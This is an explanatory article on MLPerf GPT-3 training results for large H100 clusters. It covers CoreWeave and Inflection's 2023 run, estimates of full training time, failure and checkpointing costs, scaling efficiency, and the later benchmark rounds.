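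Google returned in v3.1 (MLCommons, 2023), and AMD later became a regular submitter. In the v5.0 round in 2025, AMD's MI325X matched NVIDIA's H200 on a fine-tuning (further training of an already trained model) test, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Nvidia’s Blackwell Conquers Largest LLM Training Benchmark*. By then, the H200 was one generation behind NVIDIA's newest chips.

In the v6.1 round of 16 November 2026, Google (2026) published results for its own Ironwood chips and for NVIDIA GPUs. Koparkar (2026), writing for NVIDIA in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*, reported that NVIDIA's was the only platform with results on every test. AMD had competed as recently as v6.0 in June. Gaudi has very probably dropped out, since Intel is missing from the v5.1 and v6.0 submitter lists given by insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf AI Training v5.1 Results* (2025)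 and MLCommons.

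## What did the round show about large H100 clusters?

The results were good evidence that 3,584 H100s could train a large language model together without losing much speed per chip. They were much weaker evidence of how a real training run would go, because most of the problems that slow such a run rarely appear in an eleven-minute one. Better evidence on both long runs and larger clusters came later.

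### A borrowed cluster

Inflection AI, a startup founded in 2022, was using CoreWeave's cluster for the models behind its chatbot, Pi. According to CoreWeave, Inflection "generously donated" the computing time for the MLPerf runs. CoreWeave had to take the GPUs from a cluster its customer was using, which helps explain why it could free only 3,584 at once.

CoreWeave also described the infrastructure as "publicly available", as did NVIDIA. That was true of the type of machine, because CoreWeave had been renting out H100 servers since March. But Inflection was already using this cluster, and few others like it existed. Brian Venturo, CoreWeave's chief technology officer, said in the company's announcement that customers had historically been unable to get more than 2,000 to 3,000 GPUs from one cloud provider in one location. A new customer who wanted 3,584 H100s in June 2023 would probably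 have had to sign a contract and wait.

Two days after the results came out, Inflection AI announced that it had raised $1.3 billion and was building a cluster of 22,000 H100s with CoreWeave and NVIDIA. Inflection's chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, said in Silicon UK's *Microsoft-Backed Chatbot Maker Inflection AI Raises $1.3bn* that most of the money would go into the cluster. NVIDIA was the only new investor, according to VentureBeat's *Inflection AI sets off fireworks*, so it was funding a company that would spend much of the money on NVIDIA chips.

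Inflection said MLPerf had already confirmed the cluster's performance, but the test used only 16% as many GPUs as the 22,000 Inflection planned to install, so it could not confirm how they would all work together. Inflection also gave the planned cluster's speed as 22 exaFLOPS (22 quintillion operations a second), which is 22,000 times the H100's BF16 peak. In the MLPerf run, each GPU sustained about 600 trillion operations a second, even with FP8. At that rate, 22,000 GPUs would reach about 13 exaFLOPS, before any further losses from the larger scale.

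In August 2023 CoreWeave borrowed $2.3 billion, with H100s as collateral, according to Reuters' *CoreWeave raises $2.3 billion in debt collateralized by Nvidia chips*. CoreWeave said it would spend the money on hiring and on hardware for contracts it had already signed. It had also announced a $1.6 billion data center in Texas, and Futurum Group's *CoreWeave Secures $2.3 Billion in Debt Financing, Challenges for AI Compute* reported that it wanted 14 data centers by the end of the year. When it announced the loan, CoreWeave cited the MLPerf result but described it as training "an entire GPT-3 LLM workload" in under 11 minutes. The run covered about 0.4% of GPT-3's training, so the description overstated the work done by a factor of about 250.

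By May 2024 CoreWeave had raised more than $12 billion in equity and debt within 12 months and had arranged to borrow up to $7.5 billion, according to Kirkland & Ellis (2024), the law firm that advised it on the loan. It went public in March 2025. In November 2023 Inflection announced Inflection-2, a model it said it had trained on 5,000 H100s, less than a quarter of the planned 22,000. Microsoft hired Suleyman and most of Inflection's staff in March 2024.

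### How long would a full GPT-3 run take?

The simplest estimate divides the MLPerf time by the share of the full training that the test covers:

10.94 minutes / 0.004 = 2,735 minutes, or about 1.9 days

10.94 minutes / 0.003 = 3,647 minutes, or about 2.5 days

EE Times used the 0.4% share to estimate "almost two days", in the article excerpted in Climateer Invest's *Nvidia Leads, Habana Challenges on MLPerf GPT-3 Benchmark* (2023). That is the better estimate for OpenAI's original 300 billion tokens. Such a run would use about 163,000 accelerator-hours and cost about $365,000 at the CoreWeave price of $2.23 an hour. EE Times also warned that a full run could take months and cost millions of dollars, which fits older or smaller systems better than this one.

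NVIDIA later published a much longer estimate, even though the machine was much faster. In November 2023, Salvator's *Acing the Test* extrapolated from a 3.92-minute run on 10,752 H100s to eight days for the full data set. If the benchmark run covered 0.4% of the data, full training would take 16 hours. Eight days at that speed is enough for about 3.5 trillion tokens, nearly 12 times as many as OpenAI used. That works out to 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio DeepMind researchers recommended in 2022, so NVIDIA was probably assuming a longer, more modern training run.

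Extrapolating from eleven minutes also assumes that every token takes as long as it did in the test. That makes the estimate too high in one respect, because a real run could evaluate the model much less often, which would reduce the estimate from 1.9 days to about 1.8.

FP8 was a riskier assumption in 2023. A timed run has fewer than 400 updates, while training on 300 billion tokens at a batch size of 1,536 takes about 95,000. Reaching the MLPerf target in FP8 therefore did not prove that FP8 would work for a full training run. Inflection-2 was better evidence, because Inflection said it had trained the model in a mixture of FP8 and more precise formats, using about 10²⁵ operations, roughly 30 times as many as GPT-3 needed. At the MLPerf run's speed per GPU, this would take 5,000 H100s about 39 days.

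### Failures, restarts and saved work

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) contains the most detailed public record of a long H100 run. Meta trained its 405-billion-parameter model on up to 16,384 H100s and counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. It attributed 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware problems.

CoreWeave's 2025 *Performance Benchmarks Report* covers a smaller job, a 30-billion-parameter model on 1,024 H100s, and gives an average of 3.66 days between failures. Multiplying the number of GPUs by the time between interruptions makes the two jobs comparable. The last column applies each rate to a 1.9-day GPT-3 run on 3,584 GPUs.

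| Training run | H100s | Time between interruptions | Accelerator-hours per interruption | Interruptions expected in a full GPT-3 run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 3 405B | 16,384 | 3.1 hours | about 51,000 | 3.2 |
| CoreWeave, 30-billion-parameter model | 1,024 | 3.66 days | about 90,000 | 1.8 |

The MLPerf run took only 653 accelerator-hours, so at either rate it had about a 1% chance of a failure. This estimate assumes that failures rise in proportion to the number of GPUs, and it may be optimistic for mid-2023, when the hardware was new and operators had less experience with it.

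CoreWeave advertised its mean time to failure of 3.66 days as a tenfold improvement on public baselines, which it put at eight hours. Meta's failure rate when training Llama 3 works out to about one failure every two days for 1,024 GPUs, so CoreWeave's improvement over Meta is less than twofold.

When a GPU fails, the whole job normally stops, because every update needs the results from all of them. Engineers replace the faulty server, reload the last checkpoint and repeat the work done since then. Saving checkpoints more often means less work to repeat, but saving also takes time. In 1974 the computer scientist John Young published an approximate rule for the best interval:

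interval = √(2 × time to save × time between failures)

At Meta's failure rate, 3,584 H100s would run for about 14 hours between interruptions. In CoreWeave's report, saving a checkpoint took 129 seconds with an ordinary method and 17 seconds with CoreWeave's own software. If training stops during each save, the best interval between saves is about an hour with the slower method and 22 minutes with the faster one. Saving checkpoints and repeating lost work would then take up about 7% of the time with the slower method and under 3% with the faster one. GPT-3's checkpoints would be about six times as large as those in CoreWeave's test, though more servers would write them. Each restart would also require start-up and compilation time, which MLPerf's rules exclude from the score.

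Total losses in practice were of a similar size. Meta reported productive training more than 90% of the time, and CoreWeave reported 97–98%. Dividing the 1.9-day estimate by these figures adds between one and five hours. Using 0.3% instead of 0.4% for the test's share changes the estimate by 15 hours, so failures are not the largest uncertainty. They matter more as clusters and runs grow. Meta's job was interrupted every three hours, so Meta could not have relied on engineers to restart it by hand. It reported that only three incidents in the 54 days needed significant manual work.

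Sustained speed matters more. CoreWeave reported a utilization of 51–52%, meaning the share of the chips' peak speed that went into arithmetic the model needed. If that refers to the BF16 peak, as is usual, each GPU performed about 510 trillion operations a second. Meta, which trained in BF16, achieved about 400 trillion per GPU on 16,384 GPUs. The MLPerf run was faster than both, at 600 trillion per GPU, probably in large part because it used FP8. At Meta's speed, the same GPT-3 run on 3,584 GPUs would take about 2.9 days instead of 1.9.

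Conditions also change during a long run. Meta increased the batch from 4 million tokens to 16 million, adjusted the mix of training text, and near the end lengthened the sequences from 8,192 tokens to 131,072. With the longest sequences, speed fell to about 380 trillion operations a second per GPU. Speed also varied by 1–2% over the day with the temperature in the data center. MLPerf, by contrast, times one stretch of training with fixed settings, which a submitter can tune for in advance.

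### Larger H100 clusters

In the v3.1 round of November 2023, NVIDIA trained the GPT-3 model to the target in 3.92 minutes on 10,752 H100s, and Microsoft's Azure took 4.01 minutes on the same number. MLCommons called this system size the largest submitted to the suite and welcomed a 2.8-fold performance gain in five months. Most of that gain came from using three times as many GPUs.

NVIDIA calculated an efficiency of 93% by dividing the 2.8-fold speedup by the threefold increase in GPUs. But its software had improved as well, by about 10% on 512 and 768 GPUs. The three effects multiply:

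speedup = growth in GPUs × software gain × scaling efficiency

2.79 = 3.00 × 1.10 × 0.85

With unchanged software, the efficiency would therefore have been about 85%, a loss of about 10% each time the number of GPUs doubled. In v3.0, the loss was about 6% per doubling from 512 to 3,584 GPUs.

The same problem affects NVIDIA's claim for v4.0, in June 2024. In *Scaling to New Heights*, Salvator described "nearly perfect scaling" because 11,616 H100s were 3.2 times as fast as 3,584 had been a year earlier, with 3.2 times as many GPUs. But over that year, software alone had made 512 GPUs up to 27% faster. Without that gain, the speedup would have been about 2.5 times and the scaling efficiency about 78%.

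These corrections assume the new software helped large and small clusters equally. Comparing each large run with a 512-GPU run from the same round avoids that assumption. The 512-GPU times for v3.1 and v4.0 come from NVIDIA's reported software gains, and the last large-cluster time from its 3.2-fold speedup.

| Round | H100s | Time (minutes) | Accelerator-hours | Time on 512 H100s (minutes) | Scaling efficiency from 512 GPUs |
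|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v3.0, June 2023 | 3,584 | 10.94 | 653 | 64.3 | 84% |
| v3.1, November 2023 | 10,752 | 3.92 | 702 | about 58 | about 71% |
| v4.0, June 2024 | 11,616 | about 3.4 | about 660 | about 51 | about 65% |

Training continued to speed up beyond 3,584 GPUs, but it became less efficient. In v3.1 the largest cluster, with 10,752 GPUs, used about 40% more total GPU time than 512 GPUs did for the same job, partly because the batch could not grow in proportion to the cluster. If each copy of the model occupied 32 GPUs, the largest cluster held 336 copies, and a batch of 2,048 sequences gave each copy about six per update. With the same batch on 3,584 GPUs, each copy would have had about 18.

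A company training its own model may lose less speed per GPU as it adds GPUs, because it can choose a larger batch. Meta used a batch of 16 million tokens, about five times as large as the one MLCommons used for the GPT-3 checkpoint. When Meta doubled its cluster from 8,192 to 16,384 GPUs and kept the batch the same, its speed per GPU fell by only about 7%.

### The tests that replaced GPT-3

Llama 3.1 405B replaced GPT-3 in v5.0, in June 2025, and lasted only three rounds. In v6.0, in June 2026, MLCommons added a test using DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters. By v6.1, in November, the Llama test was no longer among the seven tests that NVIDIA (2026) listed in the suite.

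CoreWeave trained DeepSeek-V3 to the target in 2.02 minutes on 8,192 of NVIDIA's GB300 GPUs. It first announced this under the headline "CoreWeave Trains DeepSeek-V3 in Two Minutes", and a later version added "Benchmark" after the model's name. CoreWeave also told customers that they could speed up training without diminishing returns from communication. Its own results show diminishing returns of some kind, since four times as many GPUs made training only 2.7 times as fast.

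The 2.02 minutes cannot be compared with the 10.94 minutes of 2023, because the two tests have different starting points and quality targets. MLCommons could have made either test longer or shorter by changing them. The amount of arithmetic per token also differs, because GPT-3 and Llama use all their parameters for every token, while DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model, uses only a small part of its network for each.

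| Model | Total parameters | Parameters used per token | Operations per token in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 175 billion | about 1.1 trillion |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 405 billion | about 2.4 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | about 0.2 trillion |

Two v6.0 results on 8,192 GB200 GPUs show that benchmark times depend heavily on the model. According to Wccftech, Llama took 7.07 minutes and DeepSeek-V3 took 3.34, although DeepSeek-V3 has more parameters. Llama took only about twice as long despite needing about 11 times as much work per token, because the tests need different numbers of tokens and a mixture-of-experts model like DeepSeek-V3 spends more of its time moving data between GPUs.

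Training times can be compared when the model is the same. On DeepSeek-V3, 8,192 GB300s were about 1.65 times as fast as 8,192 GB200s in v6.0. In v6.1, 1,024 of NVIDIA's new Vera Rubin GPUs took 4.14 minutes, while the same number of GB300s took 8.03 minutes.

The largest v6.1 entries used 10,240 GPUs, according to Koparkar. NVIDIA ran DeepSeek-V3 on that many GB300s, and Azure used the same number of GB200s. Both systems had fewer GPUs than the 11,616-H100 cluster NVIDIA entered in June 2024.
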